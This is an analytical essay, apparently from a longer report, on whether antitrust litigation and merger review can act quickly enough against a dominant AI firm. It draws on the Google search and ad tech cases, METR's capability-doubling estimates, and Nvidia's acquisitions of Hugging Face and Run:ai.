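Google's conduct had gone on for years before the government sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had been signing the contracts at issue for more than a decade. According to PPC Land (2026), Apple first agreed to make Google its default search engine in 2005. The FTC had also investigated Google's search business, but closed the investigation in January 2013 without suing.

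The Justice Department and 11 states filed their complaint against Google on October 20, 2020. Two months later 38 more states and territories filed a similar one, and the court handled the two together. In 2023 Judge Amit Mehta threw out several claims, including one that Google had made specialised sites such as Expedia less visible in its results. He tried the rest that autumn and ruled in August 2024 that Google had violated Section 2.

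Mehta found that the default agreements with Apple and Mozilla were exclusive in practice because most people use whatever search engine is already set, though the agreements did not expressly forbid rival search engines. Android phone makers had agreed to install Google's search widget and its Chrome browser. They and the wireless carriers received a share of Google's advertising revenue for promoting its search engine.

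The harm the judge found in the Google search case could easily recur in AI. Rivals shut out of much of the market lacked the data to improve their results, so other companies had little reason to invest in a competing search engine. Google could raise the price of its text advertisements without worrying about losing advertisers.

The states lost one claim that bears on refusals to share. Google runs a tool that advertisers use to manage campaigns on several search engines, and it had added some features for its own ads but not for Microsoft's. Mehta held that Google had no duty to deal with Microsoft.

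Deciding the remedy took a second round of evidence and a three-week hearing in spring 2025, with nearly 50 witnesses. The government wanted Google to sell Chrome, possibly sell the Android operating system later, and stop paying for placement, under a judgment lasting up to ten years. Google offered little more than a three-year ban on exclusive terms.

Mehta's decision of September 2, 2025 came closer to Google's position on the largest questions. Google kept Chrome and Android and could still pay for placement, but no longer through exclusive contracts. It also had to share some search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results and text ads while they built their own systems. The judgment lasts six years.

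The two sides then disagreed about what the decision meant, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had to issue a further opinion of 95 pages to settle the final judgment on December 5, 2025. The judgment limits default agreements to one year so that rivals can bid again annually.

Most of the judgment took effect on February 3, 2026, but some of its most important parts did not begin in practice on that date. Google asked Mehta to suspend its duties to share data and supply search results while it appealed. He refused, ruling that the request was premature because the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and even the identity of the qualified competitors were "far from established". Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that in October 2026 Google was still telling the court that the government's detailed demands went beyond the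 order.

Google filed notice of appeal on January 16, 2026, and the government soon cross-appealed. According to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), the government wants the appeals court to uphold the verdict but reverse the decision to let Google keep paying to be the default. In a filing quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Even if the appeals court hears the case on December 9, the earliest date the two sides requested, the case may well run into an eighth year, because the losing side can then ask the Supreme Court to take it.

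### How generative AI changed the remedy

The District Court wrote that generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce new text or images, had "changed the course of this case". It hardly featured at first, and no witness at the 2023 trial described it as a near-term threat to search engines. By the remedies hearing, about a year and a half later, tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they would once have searched for, and the first witness treated generative AI as central.

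The arrival of AI chatbots helped Google in one respect. Mehta thought that AI companies, with their money and technology, had a better chance of competing with Google than almost any search company had had for decades. He was wary of handicapping Google in that contest, which weighed against banning its payments to browser and phone companies. But he had other reasons for the mild remedy. A ban would have hurt the companies that depended on the payments, in some cases severely. Google also had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints, so he might have refused the breakup even without chatbots.

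He also acknowledged that he had to "gaze into a crystal ball", whereas a judge normally decides what happened in the past.

Yet the order itself covers AI. Badini (2025), in *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, explains that Google wanted looser limits on its AI products than on its search engine because the 2024 verdict had not concerned them, but that Judge Mehta generally sided with the government. Google may not make payments for one product depend on a partner also using another, including its Gemini chatbot and any successor. AI companies can qualify for the shared data. They may answer users' questions with the search results Google supplies, but may not use those results to train large language models. Google objects on appeal that these AI products did not exist when it signed the contracts, and that they belong to a market the judge himself called highly competitive.

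So a case about search contracts now limits how one of the leading AI companies can distribute its assistant. If Firm B were Google, exclusive phone deals would already violate a court order, although paying for placement would not. The government would have to start a new case against a company under no such judgment, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The ad tech ruling

Ad tech is the software that sells advertising space on a web page just before the page loads. Google owns the leading tool publishers use to offer their space, as well as AdX, an exchange that auctions it. The government sued Google in January 2023 and went to trial in September 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment*. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized two markets.

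The government asked the judge to make Google sell its ad exchange, AdX. She refused on September 2, 2026, sixteen months after her verdict, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026). In her full opinion, unsealed two weeks later, she called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports. Google must instead make its tools work with competing products, give publishers more data about its auctions and appoint an internal monitor.

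Several of her reasons concerned time. She wrote in the opinion that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long effort to break up the business, although AI had so far changed ad tech less than search. She had raised similar worries at closing arguments in November 2025. According to Digiday, she thought nobody could say with confidence what the market would look like in three to five years. A higher court would almost certainly suspend an order to sell AdX while Google appealed, but rules on conduct could take effect within a year, even during an appeal.

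Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire* (2025) estimated that a full appeal could last 18 to 30 months, which would have pushed any sale well into 2028. The Current quoted Google's lawyer as saying that there was no evidence of a buyer and that moving customers to a new owner "would take years". A sale also carried technical risks. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports Google's estimate that its ad exchange handles 55 million requests a second.

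Under this reasoning, a drastic remedy becomes harder to justify the longer a case takes, because the market has had more time to change. A defendant could make this argument even more easily in a case about AI itself.

The milder order that Brinkema chose instead of a breakup can start sooner, but somebody has to police it. A Justice Department lawyer warned that Google would "test boundaries every step of the way", and the department told the court that Google could adjust its algorithms in ways too difficult to detect. An order that made Firm B serve rivals on equal terms would be similarly hard to police, because Firm B could make its model slightly slower or less capable for some customers without telling them.

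Federal agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, two against Google and one against Meta, where the court found no monopoly. Tech Policy Press' *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You Too* says the two Google cases confirm "how slow and uncertain litigation can be". The Justice Department called the ad tech decision a significant victory but did not rule out an appeal.

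### Where the time goes

The Google Search case shows the usual stages:

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Complaint to start of trial | 35 |
| Trial on liability | 2 |
| End of trial to liability ruling | 9 |
| Liability ruling to remedies hearing | 9 |
| Start of remedies hearing to remedies decision | 4 |
| Remedies decision to final judgment | 3 |
| Final judgment to earliest requested date for the appeal hearing | 12 |

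That is about 74 months, and the judge heard witnesses during less than three of them. Longer court days would therefore save very little time.

The table leaves out the investigation. Before suing, an agency has to collect enough documents and testimony to decide whether it has a case, and the Justice Department spent more than a year doing this before it sued Google. With Firm B, the problem might also go unnoticed for some time, because the chip and phone contracts would be confidential.

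The longest stage, between complaint and trial, is mostly an exchange of evidence that American lawyers call *discovery*. Each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath. In a case about distribution, both sides also need evidence from other companies, such as Apple and Samsung, which may resist handing over their secrets. Economists for each side then define the market, calculate market shares and estimate harm. They write reports, respond to each other's and answer questions from the opposing lawyers. This takes longer when the market keeps changing, because the economists may have to repeat work on newer data.

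Companies and agencies often ask for separate trials on liability and remedy, as both sides did in the search case. Separate trials avoid months of argument about how to fix a violation that the court may not find. But they lengthen the case when the government wins, because the parties must then repeat much of the process for the remedy.

Skipping a second trial on the remedy can delay a case even more than holding one. After finding Microsoft liable, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered a breakup in June 2000 without hearing evidence on the remedy. A year later the appeals court threw the order out, partly for that reason. A new judge then took until November 2002 to settle on rules for Microsoft's conduct, and another round of appeals lasted until 2004.

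An appeal in one case can also delay others. Gannett, the Daily Mail and a class of website publishers are suing Google in New York over the same ad tech. In October 2026 they were opposing Google's request to pause their trial while it appealed in the government's case, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. A defendant that profits from the disputed practice usually gains from each pause, even if it expects to lose the case.

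The European procedure has no trial before the decision, but it has not been faster. In the Google Shopping case, the Commission objected that Google placed its own price-comparison service above its rivals' in search results. The Commission spent years negotiating voluntary changes before giving up, and in June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion and gave it 90 days to comply. Google changed its results that September. A Commission decision normally applies while the company appeals, so the seven years of appeals that followed did not postpone the remedy.

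The date a company has to change its conduct matters most for keeping a lead from becoming entrenched. Google Shopping took almost seven years to reach that point, and Google Search took a little over five, or longer if measured to the start of data sharing.

### Microsoft's quick trial

Courts can go faster. Microsoft's trial began in October 1998, five months after the complaint. Judge Jackson allowed each side only twelve witnesses and had the witnesses submit their main testimony in writing. The government also had a head start from years of investigating and litigating against Microsoft, and it already held many of the documents it needed.

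If the search case had moved at that pace, Mehta would have ruled on liability in September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He would have had to choose a remedy knowing much less about how chatbots would develop. His order might have been stronger on search, but it probably would not have covered chatbots.

The ad tech case went to trial in about 20 months, in a Virginia court with a reputation for speed. The two examples suggest that a determined judge could cut the wait for a trial in an AI case to between five and 20 months. A short trial would be easiest to hold if the case concerned a few written contracts, as a suit over Firm B's phone deals would, and much harder if the parties disputed whether frontier models are a market at all.

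The Microsoft trial was quick, but it still came too late for Netscape. America Online agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998, a month after the trial opened, and Microsoft's browser came to dominate the market while the case continued.

### Whether a pending case changes a firm's conduct

The dates in these tables would matter less if companies began to behave better as soon as the government started investigating. IBM is probably the best historical example of a company doing so. It used to include software and engineering help in the price of its computers. In December 1968, while the Justice Department was investigating, it announced that it would change how it charged for them. In June 1969, five months after the government sued, it began to price much of its software separately, which helped independent software companies compete. IBM also had commercial reasons for the change, so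 it is hard to say how much the case contributed.

The antitrust case against Microsoft may have restrained the company even in a market that the complaint did not cover. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the case had distracted him and that, without it, people would be using Microsoft's phone software instead of Android. But he was explaining an expensive failure and had an interest in blaming the government for it.

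The Google contracts are better evidence because the court examined them one by one. The search case seems to have changed little in them for almost four years. Google renewed its agreement with Apple in 2021, after the government had sued over it, and the new term ran into 2026. On July 1, 2024, a month before the ruling, Google extended its revenue-sharing contract with Samsung on the same terms.

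Google loosened its contracts with phone makers and carriers after it lost. In December 2024 it amended its contract with AT&T to let the carrier choose Google for one part of a phone without choosing it for the others, and the amended contract placed no restrictions on promoting alternative search services. Verizon and Motorola received similar terms in early 2025. On April 17, five days before the remedies hearing, Google sent the three companies letters waiving further obligations, including AT&T's and Verizon's limits on rival AI services. Two days later it signed a new contract with Samsung that left Samsung free to work with other search engines and AI companies.

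The timing suggests that the prospect of a remedy prompted Google's concessions more than the lawsuit itself did. Google then told Mehta that the market was open and that he needed to do little else. The concessions were real, since its partners could now install competing products and still be paid. But partners had their own reasons to ask for better terms, as Motorola did, and Google could have restored the old terms if the court had not banned them.

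Google also kept paying for placement while the court was preparing to decide the remedy for its search deals. In January 2025, it began a contract that pays Samsung to install Gemini on Samsung phones and make it the default when a user holds down the side button. The contract lets Samsung offer other AI services too. So the case seems to have removed exclusivity from Google's AI deals without stopping Google from paying to get its assistant onto phones first.

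There is a financial reason why a pending case might deter so little. When the government wins a civil case under Section 2, the court normally issues an order about future conduct and does not impose a fine. The company keeps what it earned in the meantime unless private plaintiffs sue for triple their losses. Suppose Firm B's illegal contracts bring it an extra $1 billion and cost other people the same amount. If there is a probability p that those people will recover triple damages, the contracts are worth signing unless

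p × $3 billion > $1 billion,

which requires p to be more than one third. Google's investors do not seem to have been frightened. ABC News reports that its parent company's shares rose 45% in the year after Mehta's remedies decision, though much of that probably reflects enthusiasm for its AI products.

This calculation assumes that Firm B wants the money. If the contracts might instead help it win a decisive lead, the possible gain is much larger than any damages award, so the threat of damages would do little to deter it. A pending case would then be most useful early on, while Firm B still needs investors, partners and customers who dislike legal uncertainty.

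## Court timetables compared with the speed of AI progress

The government waited about 46 months for a court to rule that Google had illegally kept its search monopoly. One way to compare that delay with the speed of AI progress is to count how many times AI's abilities would double during a case that long.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and runs models on the same tasks. It uses the results to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

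If that pace lasted through a case as long as Google Search, the number of doublings would be

46 / 3.6 ≈ 12.8,

and time horizons would grow by a factor of 2^12.8, or about 7,000.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Multiplying 27 hours by 7,000 gives a task that would take one person more than 90 years of full-time work, and nobody could test a model on a task that long. Task length also doesn't measure market or political power. A firm whose model can finish tasks 7,000 times as long does not thereby gain 7,000 times as many customers or 7,000 times as much influence over a government.

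### How much the figure depends on the measurements

The factor of 7,000 is sensitive to small changes in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Yet a doubling time 10% longer would cut the factor to about 3,000, and one 10% shorter would raise it to about 19,000.

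METR's earlier estimates showed slower growth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would grow about 95-fold during a 46-month case, which is probably closer to what happened during the real Google case. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. Part of that drop came from new tasks, because the older set had given 165 days for the same period. The trend has probably sped up, but changes in the test make it hard to say by how much.

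Equal multiples of task length do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. A score can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better.

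The benchmark tasks are also tidier than most real work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, so their time horizon on that work is a few hours at most. Using a stricter 80% success rate, Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark time horizon is 33 times the one OpenAI sees internally.

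A 33-fold error matters less than it seems if the growth rate is right, because it equals about five doublings and would put real work 18 months behind the benchmark. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. If that slower growth continues, the figure of 7,000 is far too high for the work companies do.

### Why acceleration matters more than speed

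The factor of 7,000 describes the level of capability, and the leader's rivals would be improving too. By the earlier formula, a lead of L months at a doubling time of d months makes the leader's time horizon longer by a factor of

2^(L/d).

With a six-month lead and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the factor is about 3.2. After 46 months of steady progress, both firms could handle tasks 7,000 times as long as before, and the factor would still be 3.2. Fast progress by itself does not widen the lead. A shorter doubling time does:

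| Doubling time | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.8 months | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |

Suppose the leader automates its research and its doubling time falls from 3.6 months to one. The follower, six months behind, keeps doubling every 3.6 months until it reaches the point where the leader sped up. By then the leader has doubled six more times, so the ratio between them has risen from 3.2 to 64, although the follower is still six months behind.

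If the follower then speeds up in the same way, the ratio stays at 64. If the leader slows to its old pace while the follower is still moving fast, the ratio returns to 3.2 within another six months. So a burst of acceleration might open a wide gap for only a year or so, and a court that takes 46 months would rule after the gap had closed. The gap's importance depends on whether the leader can use that year to become entrenched, for example by taking over the chip supply or gaining control of something the government cannot do without.

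One important weakness of the formula is that it doesn't account for abilities that matter mainly because nobody else has them. If a model becomes able to break into well-defended military networks, a firm with a six-month lead would be the only one with that ability for six months, whatever the ratio of time horizons. Steady progress could therefore still produce a dangerous lead, though rivals and defenders would have the same ability after that.

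### Evidence that AI research is speeding up

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

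When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Either could be true without Anthropic pulling away from its rivals, which is the worrying possibility here. Outsiders cannot easily check which explanation is right. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers.

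Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to

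√(labour × computing power).

Labour would then have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

This simple model also suggests that a follower might keep up by using more computing power for experiments. If AI makes the leader's researchers ten times as productive and the follower's only 2.5 times, a follower with the same number of researchers would need four times the leader's computing power to discover algorithms at the same rate, because 10 × 1 equals 2.5 × 4. Firm B's exclusive chip contracts would be especially harmful in this case because they would take away the follower's best way to compensate for weaker AI.

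Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather have AI systems doing its research alone than the world's best human researchers working without AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. A suit filed in December 2026 that moved at the pace of the Google Search case would not produce a liability ruling until October 2030.

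OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are writing code and running experiments faster, but warns that overall progress probably won't speed up as much. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study needs similar judgement, which may limit how far a company can automate its research. Acceleration is a serious possibility for 2027, but how steep it will be is very uncertain.

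### Fast change as a reason to wait

Rapid AI progress can end a firm's lead before a court needs to act, as happened with GPT-4, and can make a court order obsolete before it takes effect. Both possibilities are reasons for patience, although sceptics argue that AI moves too fast for the courts.

*Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that new AI firms have appeared so quickly that authorities may overestimate how long any firm's power will last. It cites the EU's Digital Markets Act as a rule that has dated quickly. Legislators wrote the Act for large online platforms, so it covers an AI assistant built into one of those platforms but may not cover a standalone chatbot, however important the chatbot becomes.

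In *Exploring Antitrust and Platform Power in Generative AI* (2023), Kollnig and Li called the length of antitrust cases a major challenge. They also saw the established technology companies taking the lead, "leaving little room for others to compete". Three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leaders, although both took money from those companies. A regulator who had acted on the paper's 2023 assessment might have concentrated on the wrong firms.

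Forecasts of the pace of AI, by contrast, have been too low. In January 2026 Cotra's median guess was that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they later inferred from METR's report. So people have tended to overestimate how long leads last, which makes regulators act too early, and to underestimate how fast AI improves, which makes them act too late.

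The factor of 7,000 also overstates the mismatch between courts and AI, because the law has to act before a firm becomes entrenched, not respond to each new model. A ban on exclusive chip contracts would still be useful several model generations later, since every generation needs chips, whereas an order requiring Firm B to license its current model would be outdated within months. A five-year case would end in time if Firm B needed six years of such contracts to become entrenched, but it would be useless if Firm B needed only one year because its AI had taken over its research.

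### The cost of acting too early or too late

If an agency acts too early, it may weaken a company that was about to lose its lead, and customers get worse products in the meantime. It may also hand the lead to a less careful rival. Some of these mistakes are easy to correct, since a judge can lift a ban on exclusive contracts, but it is hard to reassemble a research team after a breakup.

If the agency acts too late, the rivals it meant to protect may have closed or sold themselves, as Netscape did. Their researchers will have moved to the leader, and their chip orders will have lapsed. No new firms will replace them once the lead is entrenched.

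A small extension of the earlier inequality shows how timing affects the choice. Let p again be the chance that a lead will become entrenched if nobody acts, H the harm if it does, and C the cost of suppressing a lead that would have faded. Let q be the chance that a lead of the dangerous kind becomes entrenched while the agency waits to learn more. Waiting is the better choice if

p × q × H < (1 − p) × C.

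Suppose p is 5%, H is 100 and C is 1. Acting at once has an expected loss of 0.95 and waiting has an expected loss of 5q, so waiting is better if q is below 19%. If progress is steady and rivals are close, q over six months might be only a few per cent. If the leader's doubling time has just fallen to a month, q could be well above half, and the agency should act even though it is no surer than before that the lead is dangerous.

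These numbers are invented, and the calculation generously assumes that waiting reveals the truth and that action works if it comes in time. It also assumes the agency can act as soon as it decides to, but q has to cover the whole period until an order takes effect, which was more than five years in the Google Search case. Over a period that long, q could be high even without sudden acceleration. This favours opening an investigation early and choosing the remedy late. An agency can drop an unnecessary case, as the government did with IBM, although the company will have faced years of expense and distraction.

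### What evidence would help decide

The best single sign would be the gap in months between the leader's best model and its nearest rival's, including unreleased models. If the gap stays at a few months, acting too early is the more likely mistake. If it grows, or if the leader's doubling time falls while its rivals' does not, the danger of acting too late rises quickly. Public models were still close in capability in late 2026, which is a reason to avoid drastic remedies now, but they reveal little about a firm like Firm C.

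Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Acceleration in other fields would also be informative. If AI began to choose good research directions, one of the main limits on automating AI research would be gone.

ICLE recommends looking at investment, the rate of innovation and whether small firms can raise money. These are sensible signs of competition in a market where followers can catch up, but they could all look healthy until shortly before a lead became decisive. Investors might be funding firms that cannot buy enough chips, so an agency should also check how much of the future chip supply rivals can still buy and how long the leader's contracts run.

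The companies keep much of this evidence private. METR saw some of it only because Anthropic agreed to share it, and could not publish the most useful parts. An antitrust agency can demand confidential records in an investigation, and could use them to measure an undisclosed capability lead before deciding whether it has a case.

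## Tools that can act before a final judgment

An antitrust agency can sometimes stop a company before winning a case. A firm that wants to buy a large competitor has to wait while the government examines the purchase. Courts and agencies can issue temporary orders while a case is running. Several European authorities can also apply rules that bind designated large firms in advance, without proof of a violation.

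### Buying possible rivals

The Supreme Court explained in 1962 that Congress put the words "may be" in Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which covers acquisitions, because it was concerned with "probabilities, not certainties". The government has to predict convincingly that a deal will harm competition, but it does not have to show that the buyer has monopoly power or has behaved badly.

In 2026, companies must generally notify the US government of deals worth more than about $134 million and wait 30 days before closing. If the reviewing agency wants more information, it makes a *second request* for documents and data, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies supply them. Such investigations often take most of a year. The delay hurts the company more than the public, because the deal cannot close in the meantime. Nvidia agreed to buy the chip designer Arm for $40 billion in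 September 2020. The FTC sued in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later, before any court had ruled.

Undoing a purchase is much harder than blocking it beforehand. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, and later lost a monopolization case that was partly an attempt to reverse that decision.

Merger control does nothing about Firm A, which buys nobody. It does apply to Firm B's start-ups, but they are harder to protect than established competitors because they have so few customers. Agencies commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares. When firms with shares of a% and b% merge, the index rises by 2ab. If Firm B has 90% of the market and buys a start-up with 0.5%, the rise is

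2 × 90 × 0.5 = 90 points,

which is less than the 100 points that American guidelines have treated as a warning sign. The government would therefore have to rely on what the start-up might have become.

Suppose each start-up has a 10% chance of catching up with Firm B. A court would probably not call that likely. But if Firm B buys ten of them, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one would have caught up is

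1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

The 2023 federal merger guidelines said the agencies might examine a series of acquisitions as a whole. That is the right approach to Firm B, though guidelines do not bind courts.

The EU's General Court accepted a related argument on September 9, 2026, when it upheld the Commission's decision to stop Booking from buying the flight agency eTraveli. Booking had 60% to 70% of online hotel bookings through travel agencies in Europe. According to Schrepel (2026) in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm*, the court said that a merger could do enough harm to be blocked even if it raised the buyer's share by only "a few tenths of a per cent". The harm was that the merger would help preserve a position that was already too strong. Schrepel thinks the ruling is narrow, and Booking can still appeal, but the same reasoning could apply to buying a start-up with a tiny market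 share.

### Deals that are not quite purchases

A company can get much of what it wants from a start-up without buying it. Section 7 covers the purchase of "any part" of another company's shares, so a minority stake can be illegal. The notification rules are narrower. Investors must report a stake in a partnership or limited liability company only if it gives them control, which usually means a right to half the profits, and they don't have to report convertible notes until they convert them into shares. Microsoft's early investments in OpenAI gave it a right to share profits, and Amazon first invested in Anthropic through convertible notes.

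An investor may learn its partner's plans and influence its choices well before gaining control. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent more than a year examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to review.

Another method is to license a start-up's technology and hire its staff. In September 2024 the CMA held that Microsoft had in effect acquired a business when it hired almost the whole team of the AI company Inflection, although it then cleared the deal. The law in the United States is less certain. Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a chip start-up, and hired its top executives in a $20 billion deal. The Justice Department has been examining whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review, according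 to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* reports that two former shareholders are also suing Groq's directors over the transfer of technology and engineers without a shareholder vote.

American notification rules already require the agencies to disregard any device used to avoid notification and look at the substance of the deal. But the maximum fine for failing to notify is about $53,000 a day, or $19 million a year, which is roughly 0.1% of the price of the Groq deal. A court could also undo the deal, which is a more serious threat, but it would be hard to make engineers go back to a company they had left.

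### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced it would buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models. A Taiwanese news report by 方 (2026), *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, puts the price at $11.9 billion for shareholders and up to $1 billion more to keep employees. The site hosts more than 3 million models, and over 18 million developers and 200,000 companies use it.

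Stan reports that the Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of one of the main channels through which AI models reach developers, and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. The two companies sell different things, so the purchase would hardly change anyone's market share. The concern is that Nvidia might make the models on the site easier to run on its own chips than on AMD's or Google's.

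Nvidia has less reason than an independent owner to keep Hugging Face neutral, because extra chip sales could make up for revenue lost on the site. Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million, according to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026). If Nvidia earned $20,000 on each extra chip, an invented figure, selling 7,500 more chips would make up for losing every paying customer of the site.

Developers might leave, however, if Nvidia favoured its own chips too openly, because models are files that other websites can host. It is hard to predict whether they would. They have built their habits and tools around one site, and they might not move over small differences in how well a model runs on rival chips. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and to support other companies' chips and clouds, and the Justice Department could make that promise a binding condition.

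The Justice Department's review of Nvidia's Hugging Face acquisition is part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials are also looking into whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. By October 29 the department had not announced a second request in the Hugging Face review, and Nvidia expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027.

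The same purchase would be more worrying if Firm B made it. Open-weight models are among the few alternatives to Firm B's own model, and Firm B would then control the main place where people find them.

### The EU threshold and the Run:ai ruling

The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of annual turnover in the EU. A secondary test uses €100 million, with further conditions about sales in individual countries. Hugging Face's worldwide turnover is far below €250 million, although Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue to buy it. Turnover is a poor guide to the importance of a website that gives most of its product away.

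A national authority can refer a smaller deal to the Commission under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation. In September 2024, the EU's highest court held in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina that the Commission may not accept a referral from an authority that has no power of its own to review the deal. But Italian law lets the country's authority review deals below its normal thresholds. The authority used that power on Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers share AI chips among many tasks, and then referred the deal to the Commission. The Commission accepted the referral on October 31, 2024 and cleared the purchase without conditions that December.

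Nvidia sued anyway in January 2025 to challenge the Commission's right to review the Run:ai deal (Weil, *Catch me if you can*). In March 2026, it told the EU's General Court that the referral was another "unlawful attempt" to expand the Commission's powers without new legislation (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*). The court is due to rule on December 16, 2026.

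Nvidia's concern about certainty is reasonable. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia/Run:AI referral* notes that companies cannot know "quickly and easily" whether an authority will call in a small deal. If each country has a different power, buyers may notify several authorities as a precaution. But companies can easily stay under any clear threshold, especially a leading AI company with good lawyers.

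A win for Nvidia would close the Italian route for small deals until legislators reopened it. It might matter less for the Hugging Face purchase, because Germany may be able to refer that deal without any call-in power. Germany reviews deals worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations there, whatever the target's turnover. Bologa reports that ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate the purchase.

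Even a threshold based on price can miss a deal when the target is young. In 2023 the German authority decided it could not review Microsoft's investments in OpenAI. It thought Microsoft might have gained significant influence in 2019, but OpenAI had done too little business in Germany at the time. An investment in an AI lab may have its greatest effect on who will lead years before the lab has customers.

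### Preliminary injunctions in the United States

An American court can order a company to change its conduct before trial by granting a *preliminary injunction*. Under a 2008 Supreme Court decision, the plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. Lost sales do not usually count as irreparable harm, because damages can make up for them, but the collapse of a start-up can count.

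Courts can issue these orders quickly. In August 2020, the games company Epic sued Apple, which was about to cut off the tools that Epic and many other developers used. Eleven days later, a judge temporarily stopped Apple from doing so. But the judge refused to make Apple restore Epic's game *Fortnite* to its store, because Epic had caused the game's removal by deliberately breaking Apple's rules.

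The government nearly stopped Microsoft the same way. In October 1997, it accused Microsoft of breaking an earlier settlement by requiring computer makers to take its browser with Windows. Less than two months later, in December, a judge ordered Microsoft to stop. An appeals court threw out the order the following June, partly because the judge had not given Microsoft proper notice that he was considering it.

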